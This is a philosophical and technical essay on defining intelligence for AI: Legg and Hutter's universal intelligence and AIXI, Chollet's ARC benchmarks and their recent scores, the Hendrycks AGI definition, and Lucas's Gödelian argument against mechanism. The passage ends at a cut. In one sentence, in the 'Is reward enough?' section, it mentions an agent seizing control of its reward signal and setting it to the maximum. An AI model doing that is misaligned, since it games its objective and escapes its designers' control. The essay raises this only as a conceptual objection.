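In *Unconscious by default?*, the neuroscientist Steve Fleming (2026) objects to distinguishing intelligence from consciousness by defining intelligence as broadly as "doing, or performing functions". He argues that every ability a scientist could measure in an AI system would then count as more intelligence, so no experiment on its abilities could be evidence of consciousness. Yet research on people has made progress by studying abilities that seem to accompany conscious experience, such as monitoring one's own thinking. Fleming also asks why consciousness alone should depend on biology when planning and imagination might too.

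His objection is a good one against anyone who tries to rule out conscious AI by definition. It does not affect the other two arguments, which he does not address. It also does not refute the claim that intelligence does not guarantee experience, because that claim requires only that a system could be intelligent without having experiences.

Campero and colleagues sort 14 objections to consciousness in digital machines by whether they concern what a system does, the method it uses, or its physical makeup. Block's table shows that the method can matter for intelligence even when the behaviour is the same. Tononi's integrated information theory ties consciousness to physical causal structure, so two machines running the same program could differ in whether they are conscious. One could also hold that computation is enough for consciousness but has to be analogue, in which case today's digital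 computers would lack it.

Researchers can give an LLM problems that nobody has solved and look inside it for a model of what it is describing, but they have no comparable way to check for experience. Comșa (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, considers the direct question of whether AI systems can be conscious intractable for now, because there is no generally accepted scientific theory of consciousness from which to derive a test.

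## Can intelligence be given a mathematical definition?

Block held that an intelligent machine must process information with a richness he could not define. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter ignored how an agent processes information and wrote an equation for how well it performs. Later definitions by François Chollet and by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues are practical enough that researchers have used them to score actual AI systems.

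### Universal intelligence, symbol by symbol

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and took their common core to be a general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. To make this precise, they imagined an agent and an environment that take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1, and the agent replies with an action. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will come up heads. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the winnings are the reward. Rewards take the place of instructions, as treats do in dog training, because a universal test must also work for agents that don't understand language.

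Legg and Hutter call an agent's score its universal intelligence and write it with the Greek letter upsilon:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

The agent, π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of observations, rewards and actions. An environment, μ, is a rule of the same kind for observations and rewards. E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a Turing machine can calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low Kolmogorov complexity because a short program can print it in a loop, while a typical record of a trillion coin tosses has no program much shorter than the record itself.

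The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for every bit added to its shortest program. Some weighting is necessary, since infinitely many environments cannot all count equally. This weighting favours agents that use Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, but its next value is 58. Intelligence tests count 10 as correct, and Legg and Hutter infer that using Occam's razor well is part of intelligence.

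An intelligent choice can still turn out badly. In another of their examples, a questioner pays you $10 each time you answer yes. After twelve rounds, yes is clearly the best answer, but in the thirteenth round he shoots anyone who says it. Someone not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might survive. Such luck has little effect on the total score, because a game with a hidden exception takes a longer program to describe than the same game without one, and so gets less weight.

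Three guessing games show how the sum works. In each, the agent guesses four binary digits one at a time, sees each digit after guessing it, and earns 1/4 for every correct guess. One agent, the learner, guesses 0 first. After that it repeats the last digit it saw, unless the last two digits differed, in which case it guesses that the digit will change again. The other agent, the specialist, always guesses 1, 0, 0, 1. The program lengths are invented.

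| Digits in the game | K | Weight | Learner's reward | Specialist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 2 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0101 | 3 | 1/8 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| 1001 | 6 | 1/64 | 0 | 1 |

The learner scores 1/4 × 1 + 1/8 × 3/4 + 1/64 × 0, or about 0.34. The specialist scores 1/4 × 1/2 + 1/8 × 1/2 + 1/64 × 1, or about 0.20. Without the weights, the specialist would win, since its rewards average 0.67 and the learner's average 0.58. Similarly, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue has very low universal intelligence because it excels in one complex environment but fails in simple ones that a crude learning program would master.

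### AIXI

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had defined some years earlier. It weights every environment by 2^(−K) and by how well the environment fits what has happened so far, then takes the action with the greatest expected total reward. If the three games were the only environments, AIXI would guess 0 first, because 0000 and 0101 have a combined weight of 3/8, compared with 1/64 for 1001. If the first digit was 0, it would guess 0 again, because 0000 has twice the weight of 0101. Once a 1 appeared, it would guess the remaining digits correctly. It would miss one digit in 0101 and one in 1001, for a score of about 0.36, slightly above the learner's.

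Suppose the games include every infinite sequence of digits that a program can print. Whenever this agent guesses wrong, the sequences that had the wrong digit drop out, and these hold at least half of the remaining weight. The true sequence has weight 2^(−K) and never drops out, so the agent makes at most K mistakes, however long the game lasts.

No program can be that good, because another program could run it at each step and print the opposite of its guess. The resulting sequence would be one of the games, and the first program would get every digit wrong. AIXI, which faces all computable environments and not just guessing games, is not computable either.

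Kolmogorov complexity is also uncomputable. Suppose a program could calculate K for any string. Then a slightly longer program could go through all strings in order and print the first whose K is above a million. If this second program is at most a million bits long, it prints a string that no program of its length can print, which is a contradiction. If it is longer, we can replace a million with a number larger than the program's length, since this adds only a few digits to the program.

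One can approach K from above by running many programs side by side and noting each time a shorter one prints the right string. But nobody can tell in general when to stop, because a still shorter program may be about to finish or may run forever (the halting problem). The method therefore gives better and better lower limits for the weights, and so for every term in the score of an agent that is itself a program. If we could also calculate that agent's whole score, we would know when the lower limits added up to nearly all of it, and each limit would then have to be close to its true value. For environments whose rewards we know, we could then work out the weights and therefore K. Since K is not computable, the score is not computable either.

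In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) estimated universal intelligence with a practical test that runs agents against randomly generated programs. But a high score would not guarantee success in the real world. Bill Hibbard notes in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that agents that start with knowledge of Earth do better here than AIXI, and that nobody should want to ride in a car driven by AIXI. Legg and Hutter wonder whether people would score especially well, since much of the human brain is specialized for the human senses.

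### Which machine measures the programs?

A program's length depends on the language it is written in, so K depends on the reference machine, the universal Turing machine that runs the programs. Switching machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that lets the new machine simulate the old one. That difference hardly matters for very complex strings, but even a few bits matter a great deal for environments with short programs, which carry most of the weight in Υ. If another machine swapped the program lengths of 0000 and 1001 in the table, the learner would score 0.11 and the specialist 0.32.

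Legg and Hutter knew that the ranking could change with the reference machine, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple reference machines. Eight years later, Jan Leike and Hutter proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that the effect can be large. For any agent that is a program, even one that presses the same button forever, some reference machine gives it a score as close to the maximum as we like. Some reference machine also gives AIXI, built with a different one, a score as close to the minimum as we like. To favour a particular agent, we can choose a machine whose shortest programs describe environments that give reward only as long as the agent being tested behaves exactly like the favoured one. These environments then have nearly all the weight in the score.

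Nobody has found a principled way to choose the reference machine, even if we require a simple one, for instance one with few states and symbols. With an ordinary programming language as the reference machine, Υ would probably be higher for a general learner than for Deep Blue, which matches how most people would rank them. But if we pick the machine because its rankings look right, we are relying on our own judgement of intelligence, which the equation was supposed to replace. Until somebody specifies the machine, Υ is a family of conflicting definitions.

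*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also rejects Occam's razor as the motivation for the equation. A hypothesis's shortness does not by itself show that it is likely to be true. This objection would remain even if everybody agreed on which machine to use.

### Is reward enough?

Legg and Hutter admit that rewards do not come from the universe itself. A burn hurts because of how our bodies respond to it, and an agent in full control of its reward could set it to the maximum, much as people take drugs. They reply that a fuller model would include a separate goal system that monitors the environment and rewards the agent, and that treating this system as part of the environment is only a simplification.

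The formula also measures ability and willingness together, as an examination does, so an intelligent agent that was indifferent to the rewards on offer would score badly. Their answer is that intelligence without a goal would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. This dismisses the problem too quickly, because a mathematician who ignored every prize would do badly by their formula even though anyone could read her proofs.

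Block's lookup table is harder to deal with. A large enough finite table of AIXI's actions would score arbitrarily close to AIXI, because finitely many environments carry nearly all the weight and nearly all the reward arrives within some finite time. Legg and Hutter accept this. They "simply do not care" whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or a gigantic table, and they answer Searle in the same way, arguing that understanding has no practical importance if it makes no difference to performance. Their position is consistent, but it makes Υ a definition of competence. Anyone who agrees with Block that the table is not intelligent has to reject Υ as a definition of intelligence, though it may still measure something important.

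They also leave out computing resources. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet made efficiency central, though he meant efficiency in learning more than in computing. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over some range of tasks, given what it knew beforehand and how much experience it needed. At the heart of his formula is a ratio, which he averages over the tasks:

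generalization difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience).

Generalization difficulty is roughly how much of the solution the training does not reveal. Prior knowledge is how much the system's initial contents shorten the program needed to solve the task. Chollet measures both using the lengths of shortest programs, so his formula, like Υ, cannot be computed.

Skill alone is a poor guide to intelligence on this view, because a developer can raise it by building in knowledge or allowing unlimited practice. Legg and Hutter's score also favours fast learning, but it gives full credit for built-in knowledge, whereas Chollet's formula counts it against the system. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts efficient learning as a sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it. A wise old judge who learns slowly is a possible counterexample.

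Chollet's practical test is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic concepts such as objects, counting and symmetry, so knowing many facts should not help much.

AI systems came close to solving the second version, ARC-AGI-2, in about eighteen months. Chollet and colleagues reported in May 2025 that OpenAI's o3 scored 3%. In December 2025, the best commercial model tested by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, scored 37.6%, and the winner of the foundation's competition scored 24%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the competition's winner a year later scored 91.25%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had already scored 95.8% that November, according to ARC Prize results quoted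 in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with small games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) measures efficiency by the number of actions a player needs in a game it has never seen. An AI system beats the test if it is at least as efficient as people on average. People can solve every game, but frontier models scored under 1% when the test appeared in March 2026. Later scores depend heavily on the software around the model.

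| System | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the adapted one, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. The standard setup is better for comparing models because it treats them all alike, but the adapted setup seems fairer for comparing a model with people, who can remember their reasoning between moves.

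ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions taken by those who finished it. GPT-6 Astra in the adapted setup needed fewer actions than this on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could solve the games.

### What a perfect score leaves out

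These results show that AI systems can learn an unfamiliar game in fewer actions than most people need, but they do not show that the systems are more intelligent than people by Chollet's definition. An ARC score leaves out most of what is in his denominator, because it counts only the examples or actions a system uses on the new puzzle and not the text, code and practice problems the system learned from beforehand. People's scores also leave out the years of experience they bring to the test.

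Results from small systems suggest how much the earlier training contributes. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a network that Vakde trained from scratch in an hour and a half, using only ARC puzzles. It solved 44% of the puzzles in the first version and 7% of those in the second. Vakde thinks the test is not yet saturated if one counts the data a system needs. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) finds that some systems with similar accuracy differ in cost by a factor of more than a thousand.

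Developers can also design and train a system for the test. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, used an open LLM without internet access and scored 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3. He did not train it on the test games, but he credits the scores to many design and training choices rather than to any one component. By Chollet's definition, knowledge of the test that a designer builds into the system counts as prior knowledge and should lower the system's intelligence, even though it raises the ARC score.

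*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a different worry, that the benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. ARC Prize concedes that its games, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and definite goals. It does not regard GPT-6.2 Astra as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system that can acquire any human skill as efficiently as a human can. Mowshowitz's experience with Astra supports this caution. He found that it solves extremely hard problems but is bad at working out what its user wants, even though it can infer the unstated goal of every ARC game.

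ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will concentrate on invention. Legg and Hutter have a good defence of replacing each test after AI systems beat it, which may look like moving the goalposts. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a fixed list of tests, somebody could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passed them all. Mathematicians instead define randomness as the absence of any pattern, and treat each test as partial evidence. Similarly, a new ARC test can give better evidence of intelligence under the same definition, provided that it still measures how efficiently a system learns. Inventing something may be a different ability, in which case the definition would have changed along with the test.

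### Measuring machines against an educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) defines an AGI as an AI system that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in both the range and the level of its mental skills. The list of skills comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which test results tend to rise and fall together. Ten domains count for 10% each: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing, and speed. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 about 57%, and both scored zero for storing long-term memories. These scores are from 2025, so they don't show how the systems in the ARC-AGI-3 table would perform.

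The theory covers more human abilities than the definition does. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists the theory's 16 broad abilities, which include smell, touch and bodily movement. The definition leaves these out, which is reasonable for software, but a score of 100% would therefore not cover everything a person can do.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to averaging the domain scores, because strength in one domain can then make up for failure in another. A system with perfect scores in nine of ten domains but no ability to remember anything new would score 90%, yet it could not learn a job. Multiplying the scores instead would give it zero, which seems too low for a system that can do so much else. How to combine the scores depends on what we value, so psychological research cannot settle it.

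Legg and Hutter raised a deeper problem in 2007, in response to Selmer Bringsjord and Bettina Schimanski's 2003 proposal that an agent is intelligent if it excels at all established intelligence tests. Such tests assume that the test-taker is not just a collection of special programs for answering test questions, which is true of any person but may be false of a computer. People who do well on one kind of test also tend to do well on others, which is why psychologists speak of general intelligence. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) remarks that AI researchers have debated general intelligence largely without drawing on this psychological research. Hendrycks and colleagues do draw on it, but GPT-5's score of zero for storing memories shows that abilities need not go together in machines as they do in people. A good score may therefore reveal less about a machine's untested abilities than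 it would about a person's.

### Computability, humans and training

| Definition | Can anyone compute it? | Does it depend on humans? | Can training for the test defeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | No, though sampling gives estimates | Only if people choose the reference machine to suit their own judgement | Not the full sum, but any known sample of environments |
| Efficient learning (Chollet) | Not the formula, but anyone can count ARC results | The ARC tests do, through basic human concepts and human baselines | Not the formula, which counts training as experience, but it can raise ARC scores |
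| Educated adult (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Yes, by giving the tests | Yes, by design | Yes |

Definitions of intelligence that people can compute are vulnerable to targeted training, because a test that people can run contains finitely many tasks, and a developer who knows them can prepare a system for exactly those. Legg and Hutter's definition, which nobody can compute, avoids this problem because training an agent to do better in all computable environments would make it more intelligent in their sense. Keeping the tasks secret, as ARC Prize does, prevents a system from memorizing the answers but not from practicing on thousands of similar tasks, so an ARC score is hard to interpret without knowing what the system learned from.

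## Does Gödel's theorem show that minds are not machines?

Legg and Hutter, Chollet, and Hendrycks and colleagues all define intelligence in ways that allow a machine to match a person. In *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas used Gödel's first incompleteness theorem to argue that no machine can do everything a mind can. He hoped this would free moral philosophy from the idea that people are automata. The physicist Roger Penrose later revived the argument, though Gödel himself had drawn a more cautious conclusion.

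### Lucas's argument

1. A machine has a definite, finite set of basic operations and starting assumptions. We can write these down as rules and axioms, so the sentences that the machine can produce as true are the theorems of a formal system.
2. A machine that models a mind must be able to do simple arithmetic, because minds can. It must also be consistent, because an inconsistent machine would assert anything at all.
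3. The system therefore has a Gödel sentence that it does not prove, so the machine cannot produce that sentence as true.
4. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true.
5. The person can therefore do something that the machine cannot. This holds for every machine, so no machine is an adequate model of the mind.

A machine that sometimes chooses at random between permitted operations does not escape, because the rules still fix what it could ever produce.

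A machine can go through all finite strings of symbols in order of length, check whether each is a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA), and print the last line of each proof. It will eventually print every theorem of PA, including 0′ + 0′ = 0″. If PA is consistent, the machine will never print PA's Gödel sentence G. Yet most mathematicians would accept G. The axioms of PA are true of the numbers, and its rules lead only from truths to truths, so PA never proves 0 = 1. PA is therefore consistent, and G is true.

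A mechanist can add G to the machine's axioms, but this makes a different machine with a Gödel sentence of its own. Lucas compares the dispute to a game in which the mechanist moves first by specifying a machine, and Lucas then looks for something it cannot do. He argues that one such difference is enough to show that the machine is not the same as his mind. He does not claim to be better than the machine, which may do most arithmetic far faster.

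### Turing's replies

Turing had answered this kind of argument before Lucas published it. In a lecture to the London Mathematical Society on 20 February 1947, which KubeDojo's *The Imitation Game* quotes, he asked for "fair play" for the machine, since we give human mathematicians another chance when they blunder while trying out new techniques. He said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent", but that the theorems do not limit the intelligence of a machine that may make mistakes.

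In 1950 Turing discussed what he called the mathematical objection, using his own theorem because it is directly about machines. For any machine that answers yes-or-no questions, there is a question about a related machine that the first machine answers wrongly or never answers. Turing replied that people had only asserted, without proof, that the human intellect has no such limits. He admitted that we feel superior when a machine gives a wrong answer, but he pointed out that we often give wrong answers too, and that we outdo only one machine at a time, since another might answer the same question correctly.

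Lucas had a good reply to the last point. A mechanist has to think that a given mind is one particular machine, so it does not help the mechanist that a different machine would have answered correctly.

Turing's point about mistakes is harder to answer. He distinguished errors of functioning, which happen when a machine breaks down, from errors of conclusion, which happen when a machine works as designed but produces a false sentence. The logician Hartley Rogers suggested a machine that adds unproved conjectures to its axioms and drops any that lead to a contradiction. Lucas answered that such a machine must follow definite rules, so Gödel's method still applies to them.

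Gödel's theorem does not show that minds are not machines. A program can start by asserting, for every program M, that M runs forever. It then runs all these programs side by side and withdraws its assertion about M if M halts. The assertions it never withdraws are exactly the true ones, and no formal system proves exactly those. For any consistent formal system T, a search for a proof of 0 = 1 in T runs forever, so the program never withdraws its assertion that this search runs forever, which amounts to permanently asserting Con(T), the statement that T is consistent. A program that follows exact rules can therefore end up right about the consistency of every formal system.

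The program is only guessing, and nobody can tell in general which of its assertions it will keep. Lucas could also construct a more complicated sentence that a given self-correcting machine never settles on. But to know that this sentence was true, he would have to know that the machine never settles on a falsehood. If he objects that guessing is different from seeing that a sentence is true, he has to explain how people do better than guess.

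### Putnam's missing premise

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam raised the standard objection when Lucas first tried the argument on him in a Princeton bar. He also published it in a 1960 review of a book by Ernest Nagel and James Newman, which had drawn a similar conclusion from Gödel's theorem. Putnam called their argument a "misapplication of Gödel's theorem, pure and simple", as Krajewski (2020) recounts in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem*.

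Gödel's reasoning shows only that if the system T is consistent, then G is true, and as we saw earlier, T proves this conditional too. To know that G is true, which the machine cannot prove, the person must also know that T is consistent. For PA we had a separate argument, that its axioms are true, but Gödel's theorem does not supply such an argument for other systems.

Krajewski gives the example of NF, a set theory that W. V. Quine proposed in 1937. In 2020 Krajewski wrote that nobody knew whether NF was consistent, even though people could reason about NF from outside the system. Randall Holmes and Sky Wilshaw have since proved that it is in *NF is Consistent* (2024), and Wilshaw checked the intricate proof in Lean. People learned that NF's consistency statement is true by deriving it from other axioms, and a machine that has those axioms can derive it too.

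In his 1996 talk *The Gödelian Argument*, Lucas cites Gentzen's proof that PA is consistent. This proof, too, shows that a person can know more than the PA machine, but not that a person can know more than every machine.

Lucas's main answer to Putnam is that the mechanist must vouch for the machine. In the same talk he compares this to sitting two examinations. He asks the mechanist whether the machine can prove its own Gödel sentence. If it can, it is inconsistent and fails the first examination. If it cannot, it must be consistent, because an inconsistent machine can prove every sentence. Lucas then knows that the Gödel sentence is true, but the machine cannot prove it and so fails the second examination.

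This reasoning is valid, but the mechanist may not know the answer. Lucas thinks the mechanist should then find out. However, no program can answer the question for every machine, so unless people can do what no program can, the mechanist will be unable to answer it for some machines.

Even if the mechanist does know the answer, the contest is unfair because only Lucas hears it. David Lewis made a related point in "Lucas against Mechanism II" (1979), arguing that an accusation of being a particular machine is an input, and that a machine's output can also depend on its input. Given the mechanist's assurance as a premise, the machine can derive its old Gödel sentence in one step. Lucas would say the added premise makes it a new machine, but he was given that premise too.

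### Lewis on what Lucas has to be able to do

Ten years earlier, in "Lucas against Mechanism" (1969), Lewis had worked out what abilities would make Lucas's conclusion true. He defined "Lucas arithmetic" as everything that follows from PA by ordinary logic and one extra rule. Under that rule, if all the sentences some machine produces are theorems of Lucas arithmetic, so is the statement that those sentences are consistent. The rule never leads from truths to a falsehood.

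No machine produces exactly the theorems of Lucas arithmetic. If one did, the rule would apply to that machine, and it would produce its own consistency statement. By Gödel's second theorem it would then be inconsistent, which is impossible because every theorem of Lucas arithmetic is true. So if Lucas could recognize every theorem of Lucas arithmetic and accepted nothing false, he would not be a machine.

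It is difficult to know when the rule applies, because a machine may produce infinitely many sentences and Lucas would have to know that all of them are theorems. He can know this about the PA machine, but *Is Lucas's Gödelian argument valid?* (van de Putte, 2005) summarizes Lewis as objecting that Lucas must convince us he has a general ability to verify theoremhood in Lucas arithmetic.

Lucas usually replies to such critics that he refutes machines one at a time and never claimed to beat them all together. The difficulty remains, because his conclusion is about every machine. He therefore has to be able to refute any machine anyone names, including one whose theorems he cannot survey.

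### Benacerraf's unknown machine

Paul Benacerraf tried to rebuild the argument so that it would be valid, and found that it then had a different conclusion. In Benacerraf's *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (1967), "prove" is used so that a person can prove only truths. It follows that everything the person can prove is consistent, and since this is itself a proof, the person can prove it. Now suppose that for some machine W, given by its program:

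- the person can prove that W's theorems include elementary arithmetic;
- the person can prove that they can prove everything W proves;
- W proves everything the person can prove.

The second assumption lets the person prove that W is consistent, because W's theorems are among the things the person can prove. By the third assumption, W also proves its own consistency. W is therefore inconsistent, and the person can prove falsehoods after all. So the three assumptions cannot all be true.

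Lucas's argument works only if the third assumption is the false one, but Gödel's theorems do not determine which assumption is false. Benacerraf concludes that "if I am a Turing machine, then perhaps I cannot ascertain which one". A person could be certain that everything they can prove is consistent and still not recognize the program that generates exactly those proofs when they see it written out.

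In his reply, *Satan stultified*, Lucas (1968) accepted that the argument needs philosophical premises as well as mathematical ones, but insisted that the mechanist must first put forward a specific claim. He later added, in *Minds, Machines and Gödel: a Retrospect*, read at a conference in 1990, that if a mechanist presents a sealed box, we have no reason to think it contains a machine rather than a little man. He also argued that if the program is too complicated for him to work out its Gödel sentence, other mathematicians can help him.

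With enough of their help, Lucas could write down the Gödel sentence of an enormous program, but he would still not know whether the program was consistent. His complaint about the sealed box also fails, because we can have evidence that people are machines of some kind without knowing which kind. For example, biologists might find that the brain obeys physical laws that a computer could simulate, long before anyone could write the simulation.

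According to Raatikainen's *Remarks on the Gödelian Anti-Mechanist Arguments*, Gödel's theorems refute only a mechanist who names a formal system and claims to know with mathematical certainty both that it matches the human mind and that it is consistent. They do not refute someone who believes the same things on scientific evidence, without mathematical certainty.

### Whiteley's sentence

The philosopher C. H. Whiteley thought Lucas's argument looked like "a kind of logical conjuring-trick". His reply, *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), introduced a well-known parody, the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". If Lucas asserts it and it is true, he is inconsistent. If he is consistent, he cannot assert it, so it is true and everyone else can say so. By Lucas's standards, this would show that other people have minds unlike his.

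Lucas suggests an answer in his retrospect when discussing the ancient paradox "This statement is untrue". He thinks we can dismiss that statement because we do not know what it is about until someone has made it. Gödel's sentence avoids this complaint because it is an ordinary statement of arithmetic, equivalent to the claim that a particular equation has no whole-number solutions.

This is a real difference. Turning Whiteley's sentence into arithmetic would require a formal system that captures what Lucas can assert, and such a system exists only if mechanism is true. The parody therefore does not prove that Lucas has the same limitation as a machine. It does show that we cannot infer much about someone's mind from their inability to assert a truth that others can.

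### Are people consistent, and does it matter that they die?

Gödel's theorem does not apply to inconsistent machines, and perhaps people are machines of that kind. Lucas answered that our contradictions are mistakes, like the occasional malfunctions of a machine, and that we correct them when we notice them, whereas an inconsistent machine would leave its contradictions uncorrected and would assert any statement at all.

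A machine with inconsistent assumptions need not assert everything, because it need not draw every conclusion that follows from them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* mentions paraconsistent logics, in which a contradiction does not imply everything. A contradiction may also be so well hidden that nobody reaches it. Gottlob Frege's system of logic was inconsistent, but neither he nor his readers asserted that 0 = 1 before Bertrand Russell found the contradiction.

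In the retrospect Lucas concedes that if our inconsistency is hidden deeply enough, "the Gödelian argument can avail us nothing". He replies that mechanists who appeal to this possibility undermine their own position, since they rely on rational argument while holding that reason is inconsistent. But a hidden contradiction does not make every argument worthless. After Russell discovered his paradox, mathematicians kept most of their results and changed the principles that had caused it. It is hard to believe that ordinary human arithmetic is inconsistent, but Lucas needs to know that everything people would ever accept as proved is consistent.

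David Boyer also objected that everything Lucas or Fred Astaire does in his lifetime is finite, so a machine could reproduce it after his death. Lucas replied that "when I am dead it will be easy to outwit me", but that a model of a living mind must also cover what the person could have done.

This is a good answer to Boyer, but not to someone who uses Block's lookup table, which is finite even though it also covers conversations that never take place. A larger table could cover a lifetime, so Gödel's theorem cannot show that any actual person differs in output from every possible machine. It could show this only about an idealized mind with unlimited time and memory, and we have much less evidence about what such a mind could prove.

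### A method for beating every machine

Krajewski proves that any general method like Lucas's defeats itself. Let F be a method that takes the program of a machine and returns a sentence of arithmetic. Suppose that F is itself a program, and that whenever a machine is consistent, F returns a sentence that the machine does not produce. The sentence does not have to be a Gödel sentence or even be true. It follows that F's answers, taken together, are inconsistent:

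1. Suppose that F's answers are consistent.
2. Since F is a program, some machine K produces exactly F's answers, by running F on every program side by side.
3. K is consistent, so F must return a sentence for K that K does not produce.
4. But this sentence is one of F's answers, so K does produce it, which is a contradiction.

Lucas might try to avoid this by answering only sound machines. The same proof then shows that at least one of F's answers is false.

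Lucas's method goes wrong when a machine is inconsistent. Such a machine proves every sentence, including its Gödel sentence. That sentence is equivalent to the claim that the machine does not prove it, so it is false. Checking the machine's proof in simple arithmetic refutes it, so anyone who accepts both simple arithmetic and the Gödel sentence contradicts himself. Lucas therefore has to assert the Gödel sentences of all the consistent machines and none of the inconsistent ones, and no program can do that.

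Lucas replies that he does not follow a program. In the retrospect he distinguishes an exact procedure, which a machine could carry out, from a style of argument that people learn and adapt to new cases. Krajewski answers that Lucas has assumed what he set out to prove, because the claim that people can do this in a way no program could already implies that minds are not machines.

Krajewski is right about this, although his theorem does not mean that everyone who uses a Gödel sentence is inconsistent. A careful person could choose to answer only machines they have good reason to think consistent, and all their answers might be true. But they would leave some consistent machines unanswered, and one of those may match the person's mind.

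### What does a machine produce as true?

Lucas's phrase "produce as true" is also ambiguous, since it could mean formal proof or informal conviction. Benacerraf imagines a machine called Maud. Gödel's theorem prevents Maud from formally proving her Gödel sentence from her own axioms, but Lucas cannot prove it from those axioms either. He can convince himself informally that the sentence is true. Maud can prove that if she is consistent, the sentence is true, and Gödel's theorem allows her to be informally convinced of the sentence too, as long as she doesn't count this as a proof. The objection that machines cannot be convinced of anything does not rely on Gödel's theorem.

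Raatikainen goes further and argues that a Turing machine does not have a Gödel sentence until we decide how to read its output. Suppose a machine prints the number 90. In the code we used for Gödel's proof, where "0" is 1 and "=" is 2, this means "0 = 0". If "0" is 2 and "=" is 1 instead, it means "= 0 =", which is not a sentence. The same machine can correspond to different formal systems under different codes, and to none under others.

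A mechanist can avoid this problem by specifying the code along with the machine, so it does not refute Lucas. But it does clarify the question, which Raatikainen puts as whether a formal system can capture all the truths that people can prove. For an LLM, we would also have to decide which outputs count as assertions, since it may write "0 = 1" in a story or as an example of a falsehood.

### The premise that fails

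Lucas's argument fails at step 4, because Gödel's reasoning does not show that the machine is consistent. We hardly notice this gap with PA because we are already confident that PA is consistent.

Raatikainen points out that our confidence in a system's consistency varies greatly from system to system. We are about as sure of Q as of anything, and nearly as sure of PA. Some people have doubts about ZFC, and more have doubts about systems that add ever stronger axioms about infinity to it. There may also be consistent systems too complex for people to understand at all, and one of these might prove everything that people can ever prove.

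To repair step 4, a defender of Lucas would have to provide a way to know that a system is consistent whenever it is. Strictly, the method would only have to work for systems that might match the human mind, but nobody knows how to identify those in advance.

The ability to recognize every consistent system would be extraordinary. If we add Fermat's last theorem to Q as an axiom, the enlarged system is consistent exactly if the theorem is true, as with the axiom "M runs forever" earlier. Anyone with this ability could therefore have settled the theorem centuries before Wiles by recognizing whether the enlarged system is consistent. The same method would work for every conjecture that a single counterexample would refute, provided that a routine calculation can check the counterexample.

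No program has this ability. A defender of the argument would therefore need independent evidence that people can do something no program can, which would make the appeal to Gödel unnecessary. Without that evidence, the argument does not refute mechanism, though its failure does not show that mechanism is true.

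## What follows from Gödel's own argument and from Penrose's later one?

In 1951, ten years before Lucas published his argument, Gödel reached a weaker conclusion on the same question in his Gibbs lecture to the American Mathematical Society. He argued that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems the mind can never solve. He called this a "mathematically established fact", but he did not claim to have proved either half on its own. Penrose claimed to have proved the first half. He defended an argument like Lucas's in 1989, and in 1994 he published a new one that does not require anyone to inspect a machine and see that it is consistent.

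### Gödel's disjunction

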